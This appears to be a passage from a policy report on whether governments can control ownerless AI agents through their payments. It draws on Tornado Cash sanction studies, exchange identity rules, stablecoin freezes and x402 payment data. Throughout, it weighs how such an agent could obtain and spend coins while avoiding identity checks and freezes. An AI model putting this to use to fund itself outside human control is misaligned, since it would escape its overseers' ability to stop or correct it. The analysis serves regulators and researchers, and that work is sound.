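*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the fullest study of the sanctions' effects. It is an event study, which compares behaviour before and after a surprise announcement, and it uses data on deposits and withdrawals in the four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
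|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72%. They dropped sharply in all four pools after the announcement and stayed low until the end of the data.

The study has no comparison group, since the sanctions covered every pool. The "before" average also includes the cryptocurrency boom of 2021, so some of the 72% may reflect a weaker market. Brownworth and colleagues estimate the fall separately for each pool, but the margins of error they report are practically zero. The margins are probably that small because they were calculated from only four pools, and they don't reflect the real uncertainty. The suddenness of the drop is better evidence that the sanctions caused much of it.

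The researchers also looked at the total market value of TORN, which investors treat somewhat like shares in the project. They estimated

V = a + b·Post + c·(bitcoin price) + d·(ether price),

where V is TORN's value on a given day and Post is 1 from the announcement onwards and 0 before it. The coefficient b is then the change in value that the two prices do not account for. When they compared the four weeks before the announcement with the four weeks after, b was about −$15 million. TORN had reached a local peak of $40 million the day before, which suggests that investors did not see the sanctions coming, and it lost 60% within days. In May 2023, by comparison, an attacker took control of the project's voting system and could have made the tokens worthless, and the price fell 40% before it recovered.

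With a year on each side of the sanctions, b was about −$41 million. The sanctions can hardly have caused all of this, because TORN's total value the day before them was $40 million. The longer comparison must also include a decline from earlier in 2022 or late 2021.

### Did the pools recover?

The size of the crowd a user can hide in depends on how many deposits are still in the pool, so fewer transactions do not necessarily shrink it. Brownworth and colleagues compared the average balances before and after the announcement.

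| Pool | Change in deposits held | Change in ether held |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | +1,538 | +154 |
| 1 ether | +575 | +575 |
| 10 ether | +163 | +1,627 |
| 100 ether | −43 | −4,314 |

The three smaller pools each held more ether on average than before the sanctions. The largest pool lost more than the others gained, so the four together held about 1,960 ether less. Brownworth and colleagues report that many users withdrew their coins right after the announcement, and that balances then rose to near or above their earlier peaks. They conclude that the mixer was still usable.

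This recovery may be weaker than it looks. The "before" average goes back to January 2020, when the pools were new and nearly empty, so a later balance could exceed it and still be lower than in August 2022. After the announcement, withdrawals also outnumbered deposits by 34 a week. Over the 73 weeks to the end of 2023, that would leave the pools with about 2,500 fewer deposits than on the day of the sanctions.

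Measuring privacy by the number of deposits also assumes that each deposit belongs to a different person. A pool with 500 deposits from 50 people hides each person less well than one with 500 deposits from 500 people, and some deposits may belong to people who have lost their secret notes and can never withdraw. New depositors fell by about three-quarters, so Brownworth and colleagues think that users had less privacy than before, even in pools whose balances grew.

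Nadler and Schär expected sanctions on a contract to be temporary at best, because anyone can copy the code to a new address, and OFAC would then have to keep adding addresses to its list. But a copy starts with an empty pool, so its first user has nobody to hide among. As with Farrell and Newman's hubs, each new user makes Tornado Cash more useful to the next. A government could therefore weaken it by scaring away enough users, even if it could never remove the code.

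### Two builders and most of the remaining traffic

A payment on Ethereum takes effect when it appears in a block, which is a batch of transactions. A new block joins the ledger about every 12 seconds. Specialised businesses called builders choose the transactions and assemble them into blocks. For each block, the network randomly picks a proposer, who normally accepts the highest-paying offer from a builder without first seeing the block's contents. Thousands of other computers, called nodes, then check the block and add it to their copies of the ledger.

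Block builders can leave out Tornado Cash transactions. Twelve builders made 79% of the blocks in the sample, which is the kind of concentration Denton hopes for. If all twelve had done so, the mixer's users would have had to wait for a small builder to include their transactions. But the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions generally rose between September 2022 and December 2023.

Towards the end of August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of Ethereum blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. From then until early December, Titan Builder processed nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders still included. Titan made only 10.6% of all Ethereum blocks between February and early December, but it and, for a short time, Faith Builder came to account for over half of the blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions. They could reach that share without attracting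 new business because most other builders had stopped including them.

The study's regression gives an idea of how much depended on Titan and Faith. Just before the Texas ruling of 17 August, about 1.4% of blocks contained Tornado Cash transactions, according to its trend line. After the ruling, the share fell by 0.18 percentage points, a drop that is only weakly distinguishable from chance and that the upward trend would cancel in about 13 weeks. Without Titan and Faith, the drop was 0.79 points, or around two-thirds.

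Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to the ruling, because it made the builders' legal position clearer. But prosecutors announced the charges against Storm six days later, so a builder who stopped at the end of August may have been reacting to his arrest instead, and the data don't show which.

Brownworth and colleagues also asked whether the remaining builders included Tornado Cash transactions for the money. Blocks with these transactions paid up to 23% less in priority fees, the extra that users offer for quick processing, so the researchers conclude that the motives were philosophical. But a builder outside the United States might have had no duty to refuse the transactions, and one without a filter would have included them by default.

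### A delay of seconds

Refusals by block builders hardly slow a payment down unless nearly all of them refuse. If a share s of blocks is open to a transaction, it waits 1/s blocks on average. In *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues found that 46% of Ethereum blocks came from businesses that excluded sanctioned transactions. With the other 54% open, the average wait should have been 1/0.54 = 1.85 blocks, or 85% longer than usual. They also measured the actual wait and found that it rose by 85% on average after Ethereum changed its system for making blocks in September 2022. Because Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, this increase amounts to seconds.

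If only Titan's 10.6% of blocks had accepted Tornado Cash transactions, the average wait would have been just under two minutes. With 1% of blocks, it would have been 20 minutes. Such a delay could ruin a trade that depends on speed but would barely matter to an agent paying a monthly server bill. Brownworth and colleagues call Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile because so much of it depended on one company. Titan could indeed have stopped at any time, but the mixer would then have become slow rather than unusable, as long as a few small builders kept including its transactions.

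### Cooperation weakened with distance from the user

Brownworth and colleagues found that users reacted most strongly to the sanctions, builders less so, and proposers and nodes hardly at all. The two largest proposers, who accounted for 40% of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout the study. Some other proposers never did, which shows that a proposer could avoid these transactions by choosing builders known to leave them out. But none of the proposers changed its policy during the study. The researchers also saw no sign that any of the roughly 7,500 nodes rejected a block for including Tornado Cash transactions.

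The ranking of users and builders is less certain than the rest. Users made 72% fewer transactions, while builders of 89% of blocks had withdrawn by the end of August 2023, so by that measure the builders eventually cooperated more. But their withdrawal had less effect, because the traffic that one builder turns away can go into the next builder's block, whereas each user who stops removes some traffic from the mixer.

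Refusing to handle Tornado Cash transactions also gets harder the further a participant is from the user. A user only has to stop using the program, while a block builder has to filter out its transactions. A node that rejected a block everyone else accepted would cut itself off from the shared ledger. The law is less clear for nodes too, since OFAC never explained whether checking someone else's block counts as dealing with a sanctioned mixer.

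Sanctions worked best on Tornado Cash's users, who could go to prison. This is a problem for anyone who wants to control an unsponsored AI agent through its payments. If the user is a program with no owner, the nearest party a government can threaten is whoever sells to it or exchanges its coins.

### Did exchanges cause the fall in use?

Using Tornado Cash became a crime for Americans at about the same time as its main websites went offline and some exchanges began to block transactions involving its addresses. Brownworth and colleagues think the exchanges most likely contributed to the fall, but their study does not separate the three causes.

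Only the 100-ether pool's balance shrank. This fits the idea that refusals by exchanges mattered, because people who want to turn millions of dollars' worth of ether into fiat money need an exchange more than people with a few hundred dollars do. But large depositors also had another reason to leave, which Brownworth and colleagues mention. The largest pool had fewer users to hide among, so it gave them poor privacy.

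The 307 deposits that still arrived each week show that exchanges did not deter everyone. Some of these users may have wanted to spend their coins without selling them, or expected to find a buyer who would not ask questions. It is reasonable to attribute some of the 72% fall to exchanges, but measuring their share would require comparing where users sent their coins after withdrawing them, before and after August 2022.

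The three causes would affect an AI agent very differently. Losing the website would hardly matter to a program that can send instructions to a contract directly, and the threat of prison would matter only to a person behind it. Refusal by exchanges would still hurt if the agent or its hosting company needed dollars. The case therefore supports control at the ramps if exchanges caused most of the fall, but the 72% drop is weak evidence about agents if fear of the law caused most of it.

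### Use since the delisting

The delisting removed the legal threat but left exchanges free to refuse mixed coins, so a strong recovery in use would suggest that the threat had deterred users more than the risk of refusal had. But the best-documented recent use is by a thief, who would have had little reason to respect the sanctions. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the thief had left the money alone for two months and then begun to move tens of millions of dollars through the mixer.

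Sums of that size would dominate the pools if lawful users had not returned. At $2,000 an ether, $50 million would take 250 deposits of 100 ether, not far below the 307 that all users made in an average week under the sanctions. A single theft can therefore make total use appear to recover. The number of separate depositors would better indicate whether lawful users have returned.

On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds, according to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026). The foundation said that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by the mixer and other privacy programs, but that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. Tornado Cash's contracts pay anyone who presents a valid proof, so anyone who could forge one might be able to take other people's deposits. Nobody can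 repair the contracts because they cannot be changed, which is also why the Treasury could not shut them down. If most users leave, those who remain will also have less privacy, because their deposits will be mixed with fewer others.

### The privacy objection and proof of origin

Critics object that the sanctions punished lawful users for wanting ordinary privacy. With every payment, an Ethereum user may show a shopkeeper her salary, savings and past purchases, which a bank customer does not have to do. The record is permanent, and tools for analysing it will improve. If the tracing companies' estimate is right, around 70% of the money in Tornado Cash had no known link to crime, but the sanctions applied to that money as well as the rest.

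Nadler and Schär accept the objection and propose a way to keep mixers without helping criminals. A user can use the secret note from a deposit to prove which withdrawal it funded, and can show the proof only to chosen people. Tornado Cash's standard website had a tool for this. A bank or exchange could refuse mixed coins unless the customer provided the proof, then trace the coins as if they had never entered the mixer. Honest users could comply and still keep their history from the general public, but a thief could not comply without revealing the link to the theft.

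Alice gives up some privacy under the scheme, since whoever receives the proof can see her earlier transactions. The scheme also relies on other people to insist on the proof. Nadler and Schär expect merchants to ask for it on large sales, where the law requires them to keep records, but a hosting company that charges $50 a month may see no reason to ask.

Exchanges would also have to allow for coins that someone received without asking for them. Nobody can block an incoming payment on Ethereum, so anyone can withdraw coins from the mixer to a stranger's address. The stranger has no secret note and cannot prove that he never had one. OFAC said in November 2022 that it would not prioritise such cases, but an exchange that automatically rejected every wallet linked to Tornado Cash would lock out these recipients too.

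Proof of origin separates stolen coins from legitimately obtained ones, as Nadler and Schär intended. Like a list of stolen coins, it would not stop an AI agent that had earned its ether honestly, because the agent could produce a valid proof.

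## Identity checks at exchanges and freezes by stablecoin issuers

An exchange can demand proof of where coins that have been through a mixer came from, because the person offering them is its customer and has shown identification. A stablecoin issuer seldom knows who holds its coins, but it can freeze them at any address. An AI agent that avoids exchanges would escape their identity checks, but an issuer could still freeze its stablecoins.

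### From opening an account to emptying it

An American exchange has to find out who a customer is before selling them stablecoins. A US bank must likewise collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and check enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows their true identity. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a rule the bureau and four banking regulators proposed in June, would put nearly the same duties on stablecoin issuers. Foreigners could give a passport number, and a post office box or virtual office would not count as an address.

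Most American exchanges are legally money transmitters, so they have to verify customers' identities as part of their anti-money-laundering programmes, but they don't need the formal identification programme that a bank does. More specific duties apply to transfers above $3,000 and cash transactions above $10,000.

The proposed rule does not mention AI agents, but it covers groups that are not legal persons, such as a civic club. The individual who opens an account for the club counts as the customer. By the same reasoning, the customer for an agent's account would be the person who opened it, and an agent with no person to open an account for it could not honestly get one.

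The exchange also compares the customer's name with sanctions lists. If the customer pays in dollars from a bank account, a bank has already checked the same person. If the customer deposits coins instead, the exchange can check a tracing company's database for links between the sending address and a theft or a mixer.

Exchanges keep monitoring an account for as long as it is open. Software flags unusual activity, such as a student's account that receives $200,000 and empties the same day, and employees decide whether it has an innocent explanation. If they can't find one, a US exchange must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more to FinCEN, normally within 30 days, and may not tell the customer. The report doesn't stop the payment, but the exchange can refuse it or lock the account.

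When the customer sends the coins to the friend, the Travel Rule applies. FATF's seventh *Targeted Update* on cryptocurrency rules (2026) describes this as a duty to obtain, keep and pass on details of the sender and the recipient along with the payment. The friend's exchange receives the customer's name, can screen it, and can refuse the coins. If the friend used a self-hosted wallet, the customer's exchange could still ask who owned it, but no company at the other end would receive the details or check the answer.

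### Different thresholds in the US and Europe

FATF sets a minimum standard, and countries may be stricter. The European Union is stricter about small payments than the United States. The EU's Travel Rule, in Regulation 2023/1113, has applied since 30 December 2024.

| | FATF standard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off transaction without an account | Full identity check above $1,000 or €1,000 | Specific duties above $3,000 for transfers and $10,000 for cash | From July 2027, identification at any amount and a full check from €1,000 |
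| Travel Rule | Full details above $1,000 or €1,000, names and wallet addresses below that | $3,000 | Any amount |

These thresholds matter to an agent because compute can cost so little. If a person's exchange account paid a $50 server bill to a hosting company's account at another exchange, the payment would have to carry the person's name in the EU but not in the United States. But in both places, the exchange should already have identified the account holder.

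The EU also treats self-hosted wallets more strictly. When a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and a self-hosted wallet the customer says they own, the exchange must verify that they do. From 10 July 2027, Regulation 2024/1624 will ban exchanges and other cryptocurrency companies from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that let customers hide their transactions, including through coins designed for that purpose. The ban covers accounts with companies, so people and programs in the EU will still be able to make their own wallets.

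### Laws on paper

Customers can reach exchanges in other countries over the internet, so how well one country's rules work depends partly on what other countries do. By April 2026, FATF and its regional partners had assessed 149 jurisdictions against the standard for cryptocurrency businesses.

| Rating | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | 1 |
| Largely compliant | 40 (29%) | 51 (34%) |
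| Partially compliant | 68 (50%) | 64 (43%) |
| Not compliant | 29 (21%) | 33 (22%) |

Just over a third of the rated countries had laws and institutions that broadly met the standard. The ratings measure whether a country has the required rules and powers, so an exchange in a largely compliant country may still check its customers badly.

FATF's survey of governments gives a more favourable picture than assessors' findings do. In the survey, 95 of 130 respondents (73%) said they required exchanges to have a licence or to register, but assessors found satisfactory requirements in only 59 of the 149 jurisdictions they examined (40%). The two groups of countries are not identical and some assessments predate current laws, which may explain part of the gap. But governments reported on themselves, and some of their answers were confused. A few said they had inspected cryptocurrency businesses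 although they had never licensed or registered one.

Jurisdictions are quickly passing the Travel Rule into law. FATF counts 91 that have done so, which is 83% of those that answered the question but 44% of the 205 in its worldwide network. Some of the rest prohibit exchanges altogether. Of the 91, 36 had issued findings or taken other supervisory action over the rule, and 55 never had. FATF's summary describes the 55 as "almost half", but they are 60% of the total.

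Governments have rarely applied the rules to decentralized exchanges and similar programs. FATF wants governments to license those that somebody controls, but 132 of 142 respondents had not identified any in their territory that qualified. Only four had required such services to be licensed or registered, and only two had licensed or registered at least one.

Exchanges that serve customers abroad are another weakness. Some ask for less identification than their licensed competitors, and they charge lower prices because they spend less on compliance. Only 39 of the 114 jurisdictions that answered said they license both local exchanges and foreign ones that serve their residents.

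But these foreign exchanges often depend on stricter ones. FATF describes some that posed as retail customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, because they needed somewhere to trade and a way to convert coins into fiat money. The licensed exchange can close such an account when it notices that a supposed individual is moving far more money than individuals usually do. The spam merchants were in a similar position, since they could replace almost anything except one of the few banks willing to serve them. Such a closure would do less harm to an agent that only wants to swap one coin for another than to one that needs dollars.

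### What the penalties revealed

Few researchers have tested exchanges by trying to open accounts, the way McCoy and colleagues tested card payments by placing orders. The tracing company CipherTrace reviewed more than 800 exchanges and similar businesses in 2020 and rated identity checks weak or porous at 56% of them. CipherTrace sold compliance tools, and many exchanges have tightened their checks since then, so the figure is a poor guide to 2026.

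Enforcement cases give more detail, but only about companies that the authorities caught. In the largest, Binance reached a settlement with the US government in November 2023, pleading guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, operating without a licence and violating sanctions. It agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

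Until August 2021, Binance let people open an account with only an e-mail address and withdraw up to two bitcoins a day, which were worth more than $50,000 throughout that year. An agent that needed $100 a day for compute could have withdrawn it from the world's largest exchange without identifying anyone. Binance closed this route two years before the settlement, while regulators in several countries were investigating the company. The closure was a success for the identity rules, but it came after a large exchange had operated for a long time without following them.

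FinCEN found that Binance had failed to report well over 100,000 suspicious transactions. Two other large exchanges, KuCoin and OKX, pleaded guilty in early 2025 to serving American customers without a licence. KuCoin agreed to pay about $297 million and OKX about $504 million.

An exchange can identify its customers and still fail to monitor their transactions. In November 2025 the Central Bank of Ireland fined Coinbase's European business €21.5 million because software faults had left more than 30 million transactions without proper monitoring over about a year. Those transactions were worth €176 billion, nearly a third of everything the business handled in the period. When Coinbase later checked them, it filed 2,708 reports of suspicious activity, about one for every 11,000 transactions. An agent's purchases of compute could easily go unreported even when checked, since legitimate payments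 for servers contain little that a monitoring system would flag.

### Forged documents made with AI

Most exchanges check identity remotely, using a photo of a document and often a short video of the customer's face. Generative AI makes both easier to fake. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes had been rising since 2023, many involving identity documents. Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, reported that digital forgeries rose by 244% between 2023 and 2024 and made up 57% of the document fraud it detected.

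Such figures count only the forgeries that someone caught, so they can rise because criminals try more often or because detection improves, and they don't measure how many fakes succeeded. Cheaper forgery can lead to more false accounts even if each fake is no more convincing than before, because criminals can submit more of them. An exchange that catches 98% of forged applications opens 200 false accounts a year if it receives 10,000, and 400 if it receives 20,000.

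FATF now advises supervisors to consider whether exchanges have controls against deepfakes and invented identities. The AI cases it describes mostly involve theft, including recruitment scams in which attackers used false profiles and deepfake video interviews to steal more than $1 million in cryptocurrency. These cases show that the technology can deceive people, but not how often it gets past an exchange's checks. Exchanges also monitor accounts after they are opened, and an exchange that discovers a forged identity can lock the money in the account.

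### Payments between self-hosted wallets

None of these checks applies when one self-hosted wallet pays another, which FATF calls a structural gap. Of 66 jurisdictions that had rated the risk of such payments, 58 rated it high, but only 31 of 133 said they collected and assessed data on them. FATF tried to measure the market but did not produce a definitive figure because tracing companies' data disagreed too much.

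Stablecoin issuers might be able to close the gap, since an issuer's program handles every transfer of its coin. In the United States, this possibility is part of the debate over the GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 to regulate "payment stablecoins". The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. It makes approved issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and requires them to identify their account holders.

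The June proposal from FinCEN and the banking regulators would apply that duty only when a customer deals directly with the issuer, mainly by buying coins from it or redeeming them for dollars. The regulators call this the primary market and everything else the secondary market. Their examples of secondary market activity include a person paying a vendor from a self-hosted wallet. Merely holding a coin or sending it through the issuer's smart contract would not make someone the issuer's customer.

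The following table traces a coin from its issuer to an agent and back again.

| Transfer | Must the issuer identify anyone? | Who else checks identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer sells coins to an exchange | Yes, the exchange | – |
| Exchange sells coins to a person | No | The exchange |
| Person pays an agent for work, wallet to wallet | No | Nobody |
| Agent pays a hosting company, wallet to wallet | No | Nobody |
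| Hosting company redeems coins with the issuer | Probably, the hosting company | – |

If every transfer created a customer, issuers would have to identify individual users all over the world, although a transfer gives them only an address. The regulators concluded that this would be "nearly impossible" and could cripple the industry.

### What the banks and the crypto industry want

The banks' main complaint is about exchanges and other businesses in the secondary market. In June, the Clearing House (2026) and the Bank Policy Institute, which both represent large banks, responded to an earlier proposal on money laundering and sanctions. They pointed out that the government says most illicit stablecoin activity happens in the secondary market, and argued that the proposed rules would not deal with this activity effectively. According to PYMNTS's *Banking Groups Pitch Anti-Money Laundering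 Rules for Stablecoins* (2026), they asked for clear duties for exchanges, some custodians and decentralized finance businesses. In the Clearing House's *Joint Comment Letter on Customer Identification Program Requirements for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), the two groups broadly supported the identification proposal but again asked what intermediaries would have to do.

The American Bankers Association (2026) made more specific demands in its own letter on the proposal. It wants anyone who buys coins from an issuer or redeems them with one to open an account first, even for a single transaction. It also wants exchanges to be inspected regularly and to have identification duties equivalent to those of issuers. It warns that otherwise someone who wants to stay anonymous could have a third party buy or redeem the coins, and the issuer's records would identify only the third party. Chinese-language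 laundering networks already use recruits' exchange accounts in a similar way.

The Blockchain Association (2026), which represents exchanges, issuers and other cryptocurrency companies, supports the limit to direct customers. It argues that the GENIUS Act requires this limit because the law refers only to people who hold accounts with the issuer. It objects to treating a one-off redemption as an account and compares it to cashing a cheque, which does not make someone a bank's customer under existing rules. The issuer would still have to collect basic details and report suspicious or large transactions. The association adds that issuers now generally redeem coins only for account holders, so this part of the dispute affects few people.

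It also objects that an issuer should not be liable for another regulated company's mistake in an identity check if the issuer reasonably relied on that check. It adds that if one company both issues a stablecoin and runs an exchange, the exchange's customers should not automatically become customers of the issuer.

Both sides have commercial interests, since stablecoins compete with bank deposits and stricter rules would cost exchanges money. But they disagree less about self-hosted wallets than the argument suggests. The American Bankers Association accepts that the primary and secondary markets differ, and it does not ask in its letter that issuers identify everyone who holds a coin. If regulators granted all the banks' requests, the exchange in the table would face stricter rules, but the agent could still receive coins from its customer and pay the hosting company without an identity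 check.

A Treasury proposal of August 2026 would extend liability under the Act to exchanges, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*. This would move the rules partway towards the banks' position. The Act itself lets exchanges and similar companies sell people in the United States only stablecoins from approved issuers and from foreign issuers that meet certain conditions. Its definition of those companies excludes blockchain programs and developers of self-hosted wallet software.

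The identification rule will probably arrive after the Act takes effect. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the rule to be final in 2027, take effect for compliance 12 months later, and cover about 50 issuers at first. In October, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished its other stablecoin rules but left those on money laundering and sanctions for later, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). In the meantime, issuers have the looser duties of money transmitters.

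### How an issuer freezes a coin

Charles d'Haussy, who heads the foundation behind the trading platform dYdX, told journalists that every transfer of a major dollar stablecoin runs through the issuer's smart contract, which can already block it, and that the banks had overlooked this. The Blockchain Association, which is on the same side of the dispute, writes that issuers do not approve transfers and cannot identify the people behind them. Both statements are correct, because the contract checks addresses but has no information about who owns them.

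The contract keeps a list of how many coins each address holds and another list, F, of frozen addresses. When address a tries to send x coins, the contract allows it only if

balance(a) ≥ x and a ∉ F,

which means that a has enough coins and is not on the frozen list. Some stablecoins also refuse to send coins to a frozen address. To freeze an address, the issuer signs an instruction that adds it to F. The owner still has the private key, and the coins still appear on the ledger, but they can't move. Many issuers can also destroy the frozen coins and create the same number at another address, for example to repay a victim or hand them to a court.

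A freeze applies to one issuer's coins at one address. If an agent holds $300 in a stablecoin and $200 in ether at the same address, and the issuer freezes the stablecoin balance, the agent can still spend the ether. If the agent sent the $300 to another wallet before the freeze, the issuer has to find and freeze that wallet too.

Of the two largest issuers, Tether has frozen far more than Circle. The compliance company AMLBot counted about $3.3 billion that Tether froze at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, and about $109 million that Circle froze at 372 addresses. Tether has more coins in circulation, but not 30 times more. It often acts when police ask it to, while Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing. But when the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle froze the listed addresses at once, while Tether did not, saying that no authority had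 asked it to. Tether began to freeze sanctioned addresses as a general policy only in December 2023.

After the Binance theft in October 2026, the two issuers froze $1.8 billion, more than half of what AMLBot had counted for both of them over three years. It was publicly known which coins the thieves had taken, and a single address could hold a very large sum. By AMLBot's figures, the average address that Tether froze held about $450,000. A few very large freezes probably raise that average, but an agent holding only enough to pay for a week of server time would still be an unusually small target.

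### Delays and mistakes

A freeze takes effect only after someone notices the crime, finds the address and persuades the issuer, and the issuer's staff approve the instruction. The holder can move the coins at any point before the freeze. Tether requires more than one approval, and AMLBot reported in 2025 that holders had moved about $78 million since 2017 between the first approval and the freeze. That is small beside the billions Tether has frozen, but it excludes coins moved before Tether began to act, which are probably worth far more.

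Issuers can also freeze coins wrongly. Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued Tether in 2025 over $44.7 million in coins, alleging that Tether had frozen them for the Bulgarian police without a proper legal request. An issuer can act before any court has heard the owner, so a person whose coins are frozen by mistake may need a lawyer and a long time to recover them. An AI agent without an owner could not sue, because it is not a legal person, so even a mistaken freeze might be permanent.

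### A duty to be able to freeze

Under the GENIUS Act, stablecoin issuers must have the technology to freeze, seize or destroy their coins, and must use it when lawfully ordered to. Treasury's anti-money-laundering proposal of April 2026 would also require them to be able to block and reject transactions that break federal or state law, including in the secondary market, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. Issuers would also have to report suspicious activity, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

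Together, the proposals would require an issuer to be able to freeze an agent's coins even if no one had been required to identify the agent. Control over stablecoins in self-hosted wallets has therefore moved from exchanges to issuers. Exchanges still control conversion to fiat money, since an agent or a hosting company that wants dollars needs an off-ramp.

An issuer's control is weaker in one important way, because it lets every address use its coins until it has a reason to freeze one, while an exchange can keep out people it knows nothing about by refusing service until they show identification. An agent that earns its coins honestly gives the issuer no such reason, so someone would have to find the agent's address and show the issuer a legal ground for the freeze. The GENIUS Act does not make it a crime to be an AI agent without an owner, and these proposals wouldn't either.

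Users can also move to coins that nobody can freeze. After another company froze over $29 million in a wallet linked to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. FATF directly attributes the new coin to the freeze but does not report how many people used it. Holders of the coin have to place a lot of trust in a company accused of money laundering. Holders of bitcoin and ether don't have to trust an issuer, but the prices of those coins are unstable.

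### A list of approved addresses

An issuer could reverse the rule and let only approved addresses use its coins. If W is the list of approved addresses, a transfer from a to b would go through only if

balance(a) ≥ x, a ∈ W and b ∈ W.

An address would join W only after its owner had passed an identity check, so an agent with no identified owner could neither receive nor spend the coins. FATF already mentions such lists among the controls that issuers and exchanges should use "where appropriate". Requiring every holder to be on such a list would amount to the worldwide identification duty that the US regulators rejected. An issuer also has little reason to adopt one alone, because ordinary users might leave for coins with fewer restrictions.

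Issuers may have more influence over the companies that sell compute than over agents. A hosting company has a name, an address and a public website, and it may hold thousands of customers' payments in one wallet. If an issuer froze that wallet under a lawful order, the company could lose far more than any one agent would. That risk would give the company a strong reason to ask its customers who they are, much as banks dropped sellers of pirated software once serving them became expensive. But the order would need a legal basis, and in most places selling a server to an unidentified customer is not in itself a crime.

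## Measurements of payments made by AI agents

x402, an open standard for charging for web requests, is the most widely used way for programs to pay each other in stablecoins. A stablecoin issuer can freeze the coins, but nobody has to identify the payer. The payments appear on public blockchains, and several research teams that examined them closely found that most are poor evidence of trade between AI agents. Many people had taken the large number of payments as proof that such trade was already happening.

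### One payment, step by step

Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast from a server that charges a tenth of a cent for it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe how such a payment works:

1. The agent's software requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the web's code 402, "Payment Required", and lists the price, the coin, the blockchain and the seller's address.
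3. The agent signs an authorization with its private key and sends the request again. The authorization contains both addresses, the amount, the period in which it is valid, and a number that prevents anyone from using it twice.
4. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that handles x402 payments for sellers. The facilitator checks the signature, the amount, the recipient and the agent's balance.
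5. The server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
6. After the payment goes through, the server sends the forecast.

Some servers send the product as soon as the facilitator has checked the authorization, so they go unpaid if the payment later fails. In the standard order, the buyer pays first and takes the risk. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A402* that a seller can accept the payment and then send nothing, and x402 has no chargebacks. This hardly matters for a payment of a tenth of a cent, but losing a month's server rent could shut an agent down.

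### Who could refuse the payment?

The seller can refuse any buyer, although it may know little more than the buyer's wallet address. The facilitator can also refuse a payment. The American exchange Coinbase runs the largest facilitator, and it commits in its documentation to declining payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. Only the seller needs a Coinbase account to use this service. As in the Stripe purchase, the intermediary has the seller as a customer and sees only the buyer's address.

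A facilitator has less power than a bank because it never holds the buyer's money. Wang and colleagues note that a facilitator cannot take more than the buyer authorized or change the recipient, but it can reject or delay a valid payment. A seller that disagrees with a refusal can use another facilitator, or check and settle payments itself. The blockchain's operators could also leave out a payment, but the effect would be limited, as it was in the Tornado Cash case.

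A payment that a facilitator declines never reaches the blockchain. Studies of the ledger therefore can't measure how often this screening stops anyone.

### A month of payments on Base

In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched. They collected the transactions that went through a public list of 21 facilitators, with 105 addresses, over the 30 days up to the beginning of August 2026. They kept a transaction only if it contained a payment authorization and the ledger showed a transfer of USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin, with the same payer, recipient and amount.

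Researchers found 11.64 million payments worth $639,049 in total, an average of 5.5 cents each. The payments came from 16,892 addresses and went to 84,314 addresses.

That is about $21,302 a day. If every payment was for compute, and renting a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large AI models, costs $2 an hour, that would keep about 440 GPUs running. It would cover the running costs of about 213 agents at the $100 a day used in the earlier examples. If self-funding agents were numerous in the summer of 2026, they were not paying most of their bills through x402 on Base. They could still have paid by ordinary stablecoin transfers, which Jin and colleagues deliberately left out.

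In the month studied by Jin and colleagues, receiving addresses took in an average of $7.58 each and outnumbered paying addresses five to one, whereas a normal market has far more customers than sellers. These figures cast doubt on the study's description of an active market with a broad range of sellers. The study did not test whether payers and recipients were independent of each other.

### Payments that come back to the payer

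*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million and made from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, to look for links between payers and recipients. For each large recipient, the study traced who had first put money into the wallets that paid it and where the recipient then sent the money. It treated the funder, the payers and the recipient as a linked group if one funder had supplied the payers and had few other dealings.

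| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a group that sent nothing outside | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group, which sent something outside | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

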